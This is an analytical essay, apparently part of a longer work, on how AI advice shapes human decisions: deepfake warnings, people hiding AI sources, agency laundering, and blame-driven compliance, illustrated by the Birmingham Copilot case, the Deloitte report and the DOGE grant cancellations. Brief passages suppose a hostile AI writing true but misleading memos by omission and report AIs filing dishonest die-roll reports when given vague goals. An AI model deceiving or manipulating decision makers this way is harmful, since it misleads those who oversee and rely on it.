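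The combination also may not have erased the article's influence. The refutation supplied new arguments against the policy, which could have lowered agreement while the article was still raising it. If the article raised agreement by two points and the new arguments lowered it by two, the average would return to the baseline even though both were still influencing people. A group that read only the criticisms would have shown how much the criticisms alone changed people's views. Still, the transport committee would be better off with a bad argument balanced by good ones than with the bad argument alone.

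### Videos that people know to be fake

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether a video still affects people's judgment when they know it is fake. In two of their three experiments, participants watched a fictional official apparently admit to taking a bribe. Some first read that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake", meaning a fabricated video made with AI. A control group watched a version in which background noise covered the incriminating words.

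Participants rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty). In the second experiment, the average was −0.29 in the control group, 2.14 among people who saw the deepfake without a warning and 0.62 among those with the specific warning. The share of the effect that survived the warning was therefore

(0.62 + 0.29) ÷ (2.14 + 0.29) = 0.37.

Even people who said they thought the video was fake gave higher guilt ratings than the control group. Some of this difference may be reasonable, because some of them thought only that it might be fake. Suppose someone is 70 per cent sure that a video is fake and would otherwise put the chance of guilt at 50 per cent. If a real confession would settle the matter, that person should now put the chance at (0.7 × 50) + (0.3 × 100) = 65 per cent. But many who accepted that the video was fake still explained their verdict by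 what the official had said in it, which is harder to defend.

The scenario may also have confused participants. They were judging a fictional man from a video that was fake within the fiction, and may have treated the confession as part of the story. Clark and Lewandowsky found no sign of this in participants' written explanations but can't rule it out.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in two experiments with 1,250 people each. Participants read about a hit-and-run crash, and most then saw a deepfake of a witness who named a local politician as the driver. In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness as either a respected doctor or a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Even when participants got both a deepfake warning and the unflattering introduction, the video's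 effect on guilt ratings was only about halved, compared with participants who got the doctor introduction and no warning.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that participants kept relying on the accusation because they had no other explanation of who was driving. The control group read a statement by the politician about road safety but no accusation against him. The video therefore gave participants a suspect as well as false evidence, and the warning discredited the evidence without naming another suspect.

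These experiments show only a limited amount about the committee, because fabricated evidence differs from advice. A fake confession has no value as evidence once people know it is fake, but a recommendation from a poor advisor can still be right, and people can check the reasons for it. The videos also gave no advice, so participants never had to decide whether to follow it. The experiments show that labeling a video as fake may not cancel its effect on people who have seen it, but they don't measure how much a rejected recommendation affects the next decision.

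### Distrust before the advice and distrust after it

The committee also differs from most of these participants in that its members distrusted the AI before they read its plan. People in the tissue and face experiments followed the AI often enough to pick up its habits. Someone who expects bad advice may never absorb it, and would then have less to unlearn.

Hey and colleagues used the report about the dead fish to test whether the timing of distrust matters. Some of their 435 participants read the accusation against the company from a journalist with a record of accurate reporting, and the rest read it from a blogger with a record of misleading people. Half learned about this record just before reading the accusation, and the others only after reading it and answering questions about what they thought was going on. All later read the retraction and, after a 45-minute break, rated statements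 about the company's responsibility.

When participants knew the source's record from the start, the retracted accusation influenced them less if it came from the blogger than if it came from the reliable journalist. When they learned the record afterwards, the source made no detectable difference, even though they rated the blogger as less credible. Before they knew who the source was, these participants had accepted the accusation about as readily as people who knew it came from the journalist. The reputation of the person who issued the retraction also mattered only if participants knew it beforehand.

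This is good evidence that early distrust protects people better than late distrust, at least for a factual claim about an unfamiliar event, but it doesn't show that early distrust protects them completely. Everyone in the experiment read the accusation, so there was no comparison group that hadn't seen it, and the researchers had earlier found that an unreliable source was not enough to eliminate the effect.

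The economics experiments seem to conflict with this, because the passage discrediting AI also came first and did not significantly reduce the article's influence. One possible reason is that the passage described the faults of AI in general, while the blogger had personally misled people. Another is that the accusation rested mainly on the blogger's word, whereas the article offered arguments that could persuade readers who doubted its author. The consistently wrong AI that Jones and colleagues tested likewise persuaded more people in conversation than with a bare answer. Distrust may therefore work best against bare assertions, but chatbots usually offer more than those.

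None of these experiments asked people to reject a recommendation and then choose something else. Voting against a plan might protect committee members from its influence by making them think of objections, or it might make them remember the plan better. To find out, researchers could tell some committees about an AI's poor record before they read its plan and others only after they had discussed it. They could then have all the committees vote on the plan, take the AI away and compare their later choices with those of committees that never saw the plan. Repeating the comparison a month later would test for a sleeper effect.

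Until someone runs such an experiment, the committee should not assume that its vote ended the plan's influence. Members can reject 12 closures and still believe the AI's forecast that fuel costs will rise by a third, so they would need to check that forecast separately. If the AI's plan was also the only complete proposal for closing the budget gap, rejecting it leaves them without one, much as removing the company left a gap in the story of the dead fish. The evidence on retractions suggests that drawing up another complete plan would reduce the influence of the AI's plan more than telling members to forget it.

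## Hiding that a recommendation came from an AI

The members of the transport committee knew that an AI had written the plan they rejected. Suppose instead that an analyst asks the AI how to close the budget gap and rewrites its answer as a two-page memo. A consultant reads the memo and endorses it. The committee then receives a paper that names the analyst and the consultant but not the AI. This is source laundering, because the paper hides that the advice came from an AI.

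Nobody has to lie for the AI's role to be hidden. The analyst may feel that rewriting the plan made it their own, and the consultant may never have asked where it came from. But the rewriting removes the AI's wording, and the consultant's endorsement gives the committee a person's word to rely on.

### Forgetting which ideas came from the AI

People sometimes honestly forget whether an idea came from an AI. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), 184 people came up with short ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, then wrote a sentence about each idea. They used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. A week later, they saw the sentences again and said where each idea had come from.

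| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correctly recalled the idea's source |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% |

When participants put an AI's idea into their own words, they later claimed the idea as their own about 62 per cent of the time. They seem to have judged an idea's origin by who wrote the sentence. They were about as confident when wrong as when right.

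Each participant produced 40 ideas while switching between working alone and using the chatbot, so it was easy to mix up which ideas came from where. An analyst who asked an AI for one important plan would probably remember doing so. Someone who drafts documents with AI every day is more like the participants, and if an organisation asks them months later which ideas were the AI's, it can't rely on the answer.

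### Taking credit for text that feels like the AI's

Other people know that an AI wrote something but don't say so. In the first study in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023), 30 people each produced four postcards about a trip to New York, one by themselves and three with varying amounts of help from GPT-3, an early language model. They mostly felt that the AI-assisted texts belonged to the AI. Yet when they published the cards on a website and filled in a blank author field, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned the AI on any given card. Draxler and colleagues call this gap the AI ghostwriter effect.

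Some participants said they didn't credit the AI because it was only a tool. Others said readers would be offended if the sender seemed not to have bothered to write. A postcard matters little, and nobody had told participants to credit the AI, so the study shows what people do by default more than an intention to deceive. But people give similar reasons for not disclosing their use of AI in more ordinary tasks. One respondent in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) "would probably be ashamed to admit using the tools".

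*Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of freelancers, uses the term "passive disclosure" for telling clients about AI use only if they ask. This falls between announcing AI use and hiding it, but a client who has no reason to suspect AI won't ask, so the effect can be the same as concealment.

### What people lose by admitting it

Fear of being judged for using AI is well founded. In *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), people who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less, whether they were supervisors, subordinates or professors, and whether the task was communication, analysis or art. According to a summary from the researchers' university, *Eller Research Shows Disclosing AI Use Can Backfire*, trust fell in all 13 experiments, which had more than 5,000 participants in total. Schilke and Reimann found that disclosure reduced trust even when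 it was mandatory, and that the reduction was smaller, but still present, among people with favourable attitudes to technology.

The penalty also affects how people judge someone's ability and character. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) concludes that using AI can make people more productive but makes others think less of them. The researchers' earlier poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), describes three of the studies. In the first, employees expected others to think them lazier and less competent if they got help from AI than if they got it elsewhere. In the second, people did judge AI users that way. In the third, which rewarded participants for hiring well, those who did not use AI themselves were less likely to hire candidates who did.

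People who use AI can be judged less competent even when their work is no worse. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, showed reviewers identical computer code and varied only the description of how an engineer had written it. Reviewers who believed the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9 per cent lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers.

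Disclosure doesn't always reduce trust, though. Prajod and Cools (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, tested different levels of detail with 40 news readers and found that only some disclosures reduced trust. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) cites an experiment in which readers of research abstracts speculated about AI when they saw no disclosure, while a disclosure settled their suspicions and increased trust. Staying silent may therefore become less attractive as more readers suspect AI by default. Schilke and Reimann, in an article for the University of Arizona, say it is unclear whether the trust penalty for disclosure will fade.

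They also found that people lose more trust when someone else exposes their AI use than when they disclose it themselves. Whether silence pays then depends on the chance of exposure. If disclosure costs *d* in lost trust, exposure costs *e*, and the chance of exposure is *q*, someone who cares only about their reputation does better by staying silent whenever

*q* × *e* < *d*.

If being found out carries twice the penalty of disclosing, staff do better to stay silent unless the chance of being found out is above one half. People who dislike AI impose a larger penalty, so staff have the most reason to hide AI advice from the decision makers who would most want to know about it.

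### What readers lose when they don't know the source

A reader who doesn't know that advice came from an AI can't discount it for that reason. Suppose a committee member is inclined to close two bus routes and receives a proposal to close 12. If they give an AI's advice a weight of 0.1 and a consultant's a weight of 0.4, they move to 2 + (0.1 × 10) = 3 closures when they know the proposal came from an AI, but to 2 + (0.4 × 10) = 6 when they think it came from the consultant.

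Hiding that advice came from an AI has less effect if people wouldn't have discounted it for that reason, as seems to have happened with ChatGPT's article on trickle-down economics. But readers who know the source can also know what to check, such as whether the cited works exist.

Hiding that recommendations came from an AI can also make one opinion look like several. Suppose two options seem equally likely to be right, and three officials all recommend the first. If each official is right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, each recommendation multiplies the odds that the first option is right by 0.7 ÷ 0.3 = 2.33. Three recommendations raise the odds to 2.33³ = 12.7 to 1, a probability of about 93 per cent. If all three officials are repeating one AI that is right 70 per cent of the time, their recommendations count as one, and the probability is only 70 per cent.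 A committee that believes the officials reached their views independently will therefore put the chance of error at about 7 per cent when it is actually 30 per cent.

| Outcome | Three independent advisors | Three people repeating one source |
|---|---|---|
| All agree and are right | 34.3% | 70% |
| All agree and are wrong | 2.7% | 30% |
| They disagree | 63.0% | 0% |
| The majority is right | 78.4% | 70% |

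Independent advisors of this quality would disagree on most decisions, which would prompt the committee to look more closely. Advisors who all repeat the same source don't disagree, so the committee gets no such prompt. The same problem can arise without concealment if three colleagues separately ask the same chatbot and don't realise that the others have too.

An endorsement adds evidence if the endorser would have caught a mistake. If the consultant endorses 90 per cent of good plans and 30 per cent of bad ones, an endorsement triples the odds that the plan is good. A consultant who endorses every plan that reads well adds no evidence, and the committee can't tell which kind of endorsement it has unless it knows what the consultant checked.

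### A football match that never took place

In October 2025, a safety advisory group in Birmingham decided that supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match at Aston Villa. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban. The group met again on 24 October to reconsider, and the police gave it a written report that mentioned a November 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place.

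The false claim came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. A letter to Parliament from the chief constable, Guildford (2026), traces how the claim reached the report. On 5 September, an intelligence manager used Copilot to find out when Maccabi had last played in the United Kingdom and emailed the results to the commander responsible for the operational plan, who included them in it. The manager repeated them at a senior planning meeting on 17 September, and the claim appeared in the report seven weeks after the search.

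By then, even those at the top of the force could not easily tell where the claim had come from. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), Guildford told MPs in December that it came from "social media scraping". In January he told them that the force did not use AI and had found the match through Google. He corrected this a few days later. The committee accepted that nobody had told him about Copilot and that he had not intentionally misled MPs, but criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". It also saw evidence that staff were not authorised to use Copilot.

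In August 2026, the police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), was still investigating several people, including a staff member who allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. It had not decided whether anyone had a case to answer. These allegations don't establish that anyone deliberately hid the source.

It is also unclear whether the group would have admitted the fans if no one had used Copilot. The Home Affairs Committee found that Copilot was the source of some key claims about disorder at an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam, and that a letter the police sent six days before the group's decision included some AI-derived information. But Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, attributes the police's exaggerated account of the fans' behaviour to confirmation bias. The police did not repeat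 the letter's inaccuracies in their briefing on the day of the decision, although Cooke thinks the commanders had them in mind when they recommended the ban.

### The Deloitte report

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the computer system behind its compliance rules for welfare recipients. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025. The next month, a journalist told the department that the report cited works that did not exist, including two books attributed to a real legal scholar.

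Letters that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released show that it had agreed to let Deloitte use AI to analyse computer code. Without the department's knowledge, Deloitte had also used AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations. Deloitte disclosed this in a letter to the Department of Finance and acknowledged that it had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department complained that Deloitte had apologised to it for the errors without saying that AI had caused them. It asked Deloitte to return the final payment of A$97,587, noting that the firm had admitted not following its own policy on telling clients about AI.

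Deloitte corrected the report and stood by its findings and recommendations. In its letter about the corrections, Deloitte said the new version records the agreed use of AI on the code, but didn't mention recording the use of AI for citations.

Nothing in the letters suggests that AI produced the recommendations themselves, so this case involves undisclosed AI material in the supporting evidence rather than a hidden AI recommendation. Both this case and the one in Birmingham were discovered because the AI had invented something that outsiders could look up. Hidden advice that is accurate, or wrong in ways that are hard to check, is much less likely to be discovered, so we can't tell from the known cases how common the practice is.

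### Whether the source of a good argument matters

One might object that who wrote an argument doesn't affect whether it is sound. If the analyst's memo shows that two bus routes run almost empty, telling members that an AI wrote it might only give them an excuse to ignore the figures. The disclosure experiments support this worry, since reviewers thought less of an engineer whose code was identical to everyone else's. *LLM or Human?* (2026) also cites research in which people rated AI-generated advertisements above human ones, but by a smaller margin once they knew the source.

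The objection works for arguments that readers can check completely, such as a calculation. But readers of a budget memo also rely on its author to have used correct passenger counts and considered the alternatives. The author's reliability is evidence about everything that readers don't check. A hostile AI could write a memo that leaves out the cheapest way to save money even though every sentence is true, and checking each sentence would not reveal the omission.

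Readers could judge the argument first and learn the source afterwards. This is risky when the source is unreliable, because in the experiment with the misleading blogger, distrusting the source late protected people less than distrusting it early. It would be safer to have an outside reviewer assess the reasoning without knowing who wrote it, while the decision makers know the source from the start.

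### Keeping a record of where advice came from

Because people forget which ideas were the AI's, a record of origin has to begin when someone uses it. For the transport committee's paper, the record would need to include

- which AI system the analyst used, when, and the exact request,
- the AI's full answer, including any options the analyst left out,
- which claims and proposals in the final paper came from that answer, and
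- what each person who endorsed the paper checked independently.

The committee can see from the request whether the analyst asked how to save money or only which routes to close, and from the last item whether an endorsement counts as separate evidence. Software can record some of this. Zindulka and colleagues mention HaLLMark, a writing tool that keeps a history of a writer's prompts and the AI's contributions.

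The record also has to stay attached to each claim. In Birmingham, the police could trace the false match through emails, plans and meetings once they looked, but the chief constable had not known that it came from Copilot. Readers would not have known to doubt that particular match from a general note that AI had helped prepare the report.

Administrative law offers only limited help. In *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, Talbert (2026) argues that software can distort the official record that US courts use to review agencies' decisions. Disability examiners, for example, must use a program that takes them through a series of screens and generates the official explanation of their decision. If the program leaves no room for a legally valid line of reasoning, a court cannot tell that the reasoning is missing.

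American agencies must usually invite public comment before adopting binding rules. In an opinion article, Talbert proposes treating some software changes as such rules and requiring agencies to disclose how mandatory systems restrict officials' reasoning in decisions about matters such as benefits or liberty. The proposal isn't settled law, and it wouldn't cover a search like the one in Birmingham, because nobody had required the intelligence manager to use Copilot.

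Rules that require disclosure still depend on people reporting their AI use honestly. In design sessions for *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026), participants often described disclosure as an honour system, because nobody could verify what authors disclosed. Several preferred to describe their AI use in abstract terms because they worried about how readers would react. Such a vague description can satisfy a rule and still leave readers unsure which claims to doubt.

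People may be more likely to credit an AI if the form lists it as a possible author. In their second study, Draxler and colleagues gave 96 people a menu of authors that included the AI, and 74 per cent credited it for an AI-written postcard. In the first study, which had a blank author field, the highest figure was 23 per cent. The studies differed in other ways, but seeing the option probably reminded people that they could credit an AI.

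An organisation could also make disclosure less risky for staff by marking AI-derived claims in the paper but keeping the user's name in an internal log. Readers could still give those claims less weight. Automatic logs on work computers would discourage staff from hiding their AI use, because they would be more likely to be found out.

None of this would catch an analyst who consults a chatbot on a personal phone. If the organisation has banned such tools, the risk of punishment gives the analyst even more reason to say nothing. A ban could therefore leave the committee with nearly as much AI advice as before and less chance of recognising it.

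## Using an AI's advice as cover, and who is then held to account

Besides hiding an AI's role in their decisions, officials can present their own decisions as the AI's. If the transport committee had closed all 12 bus routes on the AI's list, it could have told angry passengers that the AI chose them. The committee could also use the list as cover after rejecting most of it. By announcing that the AI had recommended 12 closures and the committee had allowed only four, members could get passengers to talk about the eight routes still running instead of asking why any were closed.

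Accountability means having to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences. The committee is accountable to voters, who can demand its reasons and vote its members out. An AI system can generate an explanation, but nobody can vote it out, sue it or cut its pay. If the committee refers every question to the AI, passengers may get an explanation but have no one to hold accountable for the decision.

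### When pointing to an AI becomes agency laundering

People who say that an AI influenced them may simply be telling the truth. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, set out what makes some cases wrong. They compare agency laundering with money laundering, in which criminals mix illegal cash with the takings of a lawful business. By their definition, people launder their agency when five conditions hold:

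1. They are morally responsible for some area of decisions.
2. They give something else, such as a committee or a computer program, a part in causing what happens there.
3. They state or imply that it has morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. This obscures how far they caused the outcome themselves.
5. As a result, they fail to account properly for events for which they are responsible.

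One of their cases is the Houston school district, which set out in 2012 to dismiss its least effective teachers. It used EVAAS, a program that estimates from test results how much each teacher contributes to pupils' progress. In the first three years, the district removed 20 to 25 per cent of the teachers the program rated ineffective.

The first three conditions clearly hold. The district was responsible for hiring and firing, it let the scores affect who lost their job, and it defended them as a reliable measure of pupils' progress. Rubel and colleagues argue that the fourth holds because this defence drew attention away from whether teachers had much control over that progress. The American Statistical Association had said that most studies find teachers have only a marginal effect on pupils' test scores.

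The fourth condition is the most doubtful one here, because everyone knew that the district had chosen the program and was dismissing people based on its scores. Giving a bad reason in public does not hide one's part in a decision. The case for the fifth condition is stronger, because the district could not properly explain individual dismissals. The program was proprietary, so teachers couldn't check their scores. The district also told them that it would not correct an individual score, since that would mean paying to rerun the analysis for everyone and might change other teachers' results.

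Rubel and colleagues contrast Houston with the sentencing of Eric Loomis, whom the COMPAS program had rated high-risk. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence because the trial judge had given independent reasons for it, and it barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Rubel and colleagues conclude that the court kept responsibility with the judge, but they accept that he might have found reasons to fit a conclusion prompted by the score, thereby hiding the program's influence rather than his own.

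### Many people at fault, nobody at fault, or the wrong person blamed

Suppose the committee adopts part of an AI's plan, and dialysis patients can no longer reach the hospital by bus. The analyst says she only passed on the plan, the committee says it relied on the analyst, and the software company says its product only gives advice. This is accountability diffusion, in which responsibility spreads across people and systems until nobody clearly has to answer for a decision. It can happen unplanned, whereas agency laundering requires someone to obscure their own part.

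A responsibility gap exists when nobody is rightly to blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that this can happen with systems that keep learning while in use, because no one can predict or control what they will do. A "moral crumple zone", by contrast, is a person who takes the blame for a failure over which they had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named it after the part of a car that crumples to protect the people inside. The junior planner who clicked "approve" would be one if the bus committee sacked them.

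| | Who is at fault | Who takes the blame |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability diffusion | Several people, each in part | Nobody, because each points to another |
| Responsibility gap | Nobody | Nobody, or someone who doesn't deserve it |
| Moral crumple zone | Mainly those who designed or imposed the system | The person nearest to the failure |
| Agency laundering | The person who brought in the system | The system, or nobody |

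Officials can also claim a responsibility gap that doesn't exist. Rubel and colleagues adapt an example from Matthias in which a toy robot learns its way around a home and knocks over a child. If the manufacturer says nobody could have predicted what the robot would learn, it diverts attention from its own decision to sell a toy it had not fully tested. The same excuse is even weaker for AI advice, because a person can check the advice before making the final choice. The committee didn't need to predict the AI's proposal to ask which routes served the hospital.

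### How fear of blame gives an AI influence without trust

Besides changing what people believe, want or think of, an AI can influence a decision by making one choice more dangerous for the person who makes it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this effect with a decision maker who chooses between a safe and a risky action, such as detaining or releasing a defendant. Either choice can be a mistake, and a mistake is worse for the decision maker if it went against the algorithm's recommendation.

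Let *b* be the cost of detaining someone who would have behaved well and *c* the cost of releasing someone who goes on to offend. If the algorithm recommended detention, the judge who releases that person suffers an additional cost *k*, perhaps in the form of an audit or hostile press coverage. For a defendant who will offend with probability *p*, the judge's expected cost is *p*(*c* + *k*) for release and (1 − *p*)*b* for detention. Release costs the judge less whenever

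*p* < *b* ÷ (*b* + *c* + *k*).

If *b* and *c* are both 1 and there is no extra penalty, the judge releases anyone whose risk is below 0.5. If the extra penalty *k* is also 1, the threshold falls to 1 ÷ 3, or about 0.33. The judge now detains defendants with risks between 0.33 and 0.5, even though the judge's opinion of each defendant has not changed.

A judge who has considered everything might give a defendant a 40 per cent chance of offending. The expected harm to the public is then 0.4 if the judge releases the defendant and 0.6 if the judge detains them. But the penalty doubles the judge's own expected loss from release to 0.8, so detention looks better to the judge. The penalty therefore raises the expected harm to the public by half, from 0.4 to 0.6.

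This kind of influence doesn't depend on trust. It can occur when a judge expects other people to ask why they ignored the algorithm. The judge could be certain that the algorithm was guessing, give its advice no weight as evidence, and still follow it to avoid the penalty. Writing down an estimate of the risk before seeing the advice would not prevent this, because the advice changes the judge's decision without changing the estimate.

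In the model, a judge may also face an extra penalty for wrongly detaining a defendant whom the algorithm recommended releasing. In practice this penalty is probably smaller, because a detained defendant cannot show that they would have behaved well. Judges may therefore find it harder to overrule an algorithm that recommends caution than one that recommends taking a risk.

McLaughlin and Spiess show that a designer can reduce the distortion by less often issuing the recommendation that is risky to ignore, or by giving no recommendation when the algorithm is unsure. Giving no recommendation withholds some information but leaves the judge free to act on what they know. Both remedies assume the designer wants good decisions. A hostile designer would attach the strongest warnings to the choices it wanted to prevent.

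### What happened to bail in Kentucky

The model is hard to test on real decisions because courts usually receive an algorithm's predictions and recommendations together. Kentucky introduced them separately. The state has scored defendants' risk since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*, but until June 2011 nobody told judges what to do with the scores. A new law then recommended release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the scoring method stayed the same.

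Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used records of about 131,000 cases to measure the effect of the recommendation alone. She first compared changes in bail decisions for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, who received the recommendation, with those for high-risk defendants, who didn't. Lenient decisions for the first two groups rose by about 50 per cent relative to the high-risk group.

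Defendants with high and low scores differ in many ways, so Albright then compared those just either side of the cutoff. Scores ran from 0 to 24, and 14 or more counted as high. Defendants who scored 13 and 14 are much alike, but only those who scored 13 got the lenient recommendation. Even before the law took effect, judges heard different risk labels for the two scores, so she measured how much the gap between them grew afterwards. This gave an increase of around 40 per cent.

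Some of that increase could still have come from the predictions, because the law required judges to consider the risk level, which had previously been optional, and some may have been hearing it for the first time. To estimate how often judges had already used it, Albright compared decisions on either side of the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't, before and after the law. The comparison implied that judges had already been using the risk levels in about 80 per cent of cases. After adjusting for the other 20 per cent, she concluded that the recommendation raised the rate of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent for defendants near the high-risk cutoff. These are relative increases, so a rate of 20 per cent would rise to between 26 and 28 per cent.

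She also checked people charged with misdemeanours who had none of the listed risk factors. A judge can easily see that such a person is low-risk without an algorithm, yet lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points for this group too. She excluded offences for which the same law directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests, because this change would have affected which defendants came before the judges.

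This is strong evidence that the recommendation changed decisions. Albright attributes the change to reduced liability for judges. If a released defendant committed a crime, the judge could point out that the state legislature had recommended release. In her model, the penalty for a mistake is lower if the judge followed the recommendation, whereas in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, the penalty is higher if the decision maker defied it. Either change makes people more likely to comply.

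But nobody measured how much blame the judges expected, and the results fit other explanations:

- The recommendation may have told judges something new. A label of "moderate" ranks a defendant above some people and below others, but doesn't say whether the risk is acceptable. A judge could have taken the recommendation as expert opinion that it was.
- Judges may have thought it their duty to respect the legislature's wishes, whether or not anyone would blame them.
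- Following the recommendation took slightly less effort. Judges who overrode it had to give a reason, although a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

Albright has become more cautious about the cause. The 2024 version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* referred to "reputational cover" in its abstract, and the 2025 version referred to reduced liability. In the abstract now on her employer's website, Albright still reports the increase of 30 to 40 per cent, but says only that the results are consistent with recommendations changing the cost of certain decisions. Researchers could test the reputational explanation by checking whether judges about to face an election responded most strongly.

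More lenient bail does not necessarily lower incarceration rates, since a defendant who would have paid money bail goes free either way. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) reports that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on those rates, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations.

The Kentucky case also shows that cover can be useful. Suppose wrongful detention and wrongful release are equally harmful, but the public blames judges three times as much for wrongful release because it is the only mistake people can see. With *b* = 1 and *c* = 3, a judge releases only defendants whose risk is below 0.25. If a recommendation to release removes two thirds of the blame for wrongful release, *c* falls to 1 and the threshold rises to 0.5, which is the right level when the two mistakes are equally harmful. Here cover corrects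 a distortion, so removing it would make decisions worse.

### Whether observers blame people for overriding an AI

These explanations assume that other people treat a mistake differently depending on what the AI advised. Experiments with mock jurors support half of this assumption. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 people to judge a patient's lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. Some read that the radiologist had worked without AI, some that an AI had also missed the problem, and some that the AI had found it but the radiologist had disagreed. The table shows how many sided with the patient.

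| What the radiologist missed | No AI | AI missed it too | AI found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 56% | 50% | 73% |
| Cancer | 65% | 64% | 79% |

Disagreeing with an AI that turned out to be right made the radiologist look considerably worse. Agreeing with one that was wrong did not reliably protect the radiologist, since the small differences between the first two columns could be due to chance. If real juries reacted the same way, doctors would have reason to fear overriding an AI, but they couldn't expect to escape blame by following it.

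The extra blame may be fair. If the AI found the brain bleed, the bleed was visible on the scan, which is some evidence that a careful radiologist would have seen it. The radiologist had also received a warning. To isolate the penalty for overriding an AI, researchers could add a group in which a colleague gave the same warning. They could also test cases where the radiologist overrides the AI and harms a healthy patient by treating them, since people may judge a false alarm less severely than a missed illness.

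*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) describes an experiment in which about 2,000 American adults judged a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, doctors who accepted its advice faced less risk of liability than those who rejected it. When it had recommended unusual care, doctors who rejected the advice and provided standard care gained no similar protection.

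All of these doctors had received AI advice, so the experiment couldn't show whether following it made them look better than having no advice would have. The results do suggest that observers consider both what the doctor did and whether the AI supported it. A doctor who distrusts an AI's unusual recommendation can't assume that keeping to normal practice will satisfy a jury.

People may also use an AI to avoid blaming themselves. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis and colleagues had participants report die rolls and paid them more for higher numbers. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Honesty fell to about 75 per cent when participants had to give an AI explicit rules for reporting, and to between 12 and 16 per cent when they only had to set the AI's general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit.

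Participants seem to have been more willing to profit from a lie if they didn't have to tell it themselves or explicitly ask for it. They were delegating to the AI rather than taking its advice, since no person reviewed its report before it counted. But an official can be just as vague when asking for advice. An official who asks an AI to "find savings in the bus budget" leaves the AI to name the neighbourhoods that will lose their buses, and never has to ask for that result.

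### ChatGPT and the cancelled humanities grants

In April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants that the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency, had awarded to scholars, writers and institutions. The grants were worth over $100 million. Several of those affected sued, and their lawsuit revealed how officials had chosen which grants to cancel. The most detailed account is the federal judge's ruling, McMahon (2026), in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

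President Trump had ordered agencies to end diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes. The endowment's staff rated how closely each grant related to DEI and similar subjects. Two officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the administration had set up to cut spending, then took over the review. Neither had any experience with grants or the humanities. One of them, Justin Fox, gave ChatGPT a short description of each grant that staff had marked as unrelated and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer yes or no and give a reason in under 120 characters.

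Fox did not define DEI for ChatGPT and didn't know how it understood the term. ChatGPT flagged a project to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses because they would shed light on Jewish thought. It also flagged a history of how the plastics industry had influenced city building codes, but the reason it gave only summarised the project and ended in "#DEI". Fox put these answers into the lists of grants to cancel, under the heading "DEI Rationale".

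The endowment's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, received the lists without learning that ChatGPT had written the reasons. He asked DOGE to spare grants whose stated reason showed no link to DEI, but acknowledged in the same email that the decision was DOGE's. The two officials refused. DOGE staff then wrote the cancellation letters, added McDonald's typed signature and sent them from an address outside the agency. About 40 grants from the Biden administration survived.

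It is unclear how much ChatGPT affected which grants were cancelled. Before using it, Fox had already searched the descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "equality" and made a list called "Craziest Grants". McDonald testified that the aim was to start with "a clean slate". Officials who meant to cancel nearly everything would probably have done so without a chatbot, and when McDonald pointed out that some of ChatGPT's reasons didn't support cancellation, they largely disregarded those reasons. ChatGPT may have led them to cancel some grants that staff had cleared, but it seems mainly to have supplied a written reason for each decision.

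The case fits agency laundering, although ChatGPT was not the cover at first. The letters cited the agency's priorities and an executive order, without mentioning ChatGPT. They were signed with McDonald's name, which made the agency's lawful head appear to have made DOGE's decision. Even PBS's *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* still says that McDonald sent the letters. He had little control over the decision, which puts him close to Elish's crumple zone, but he let DOGE use his name.

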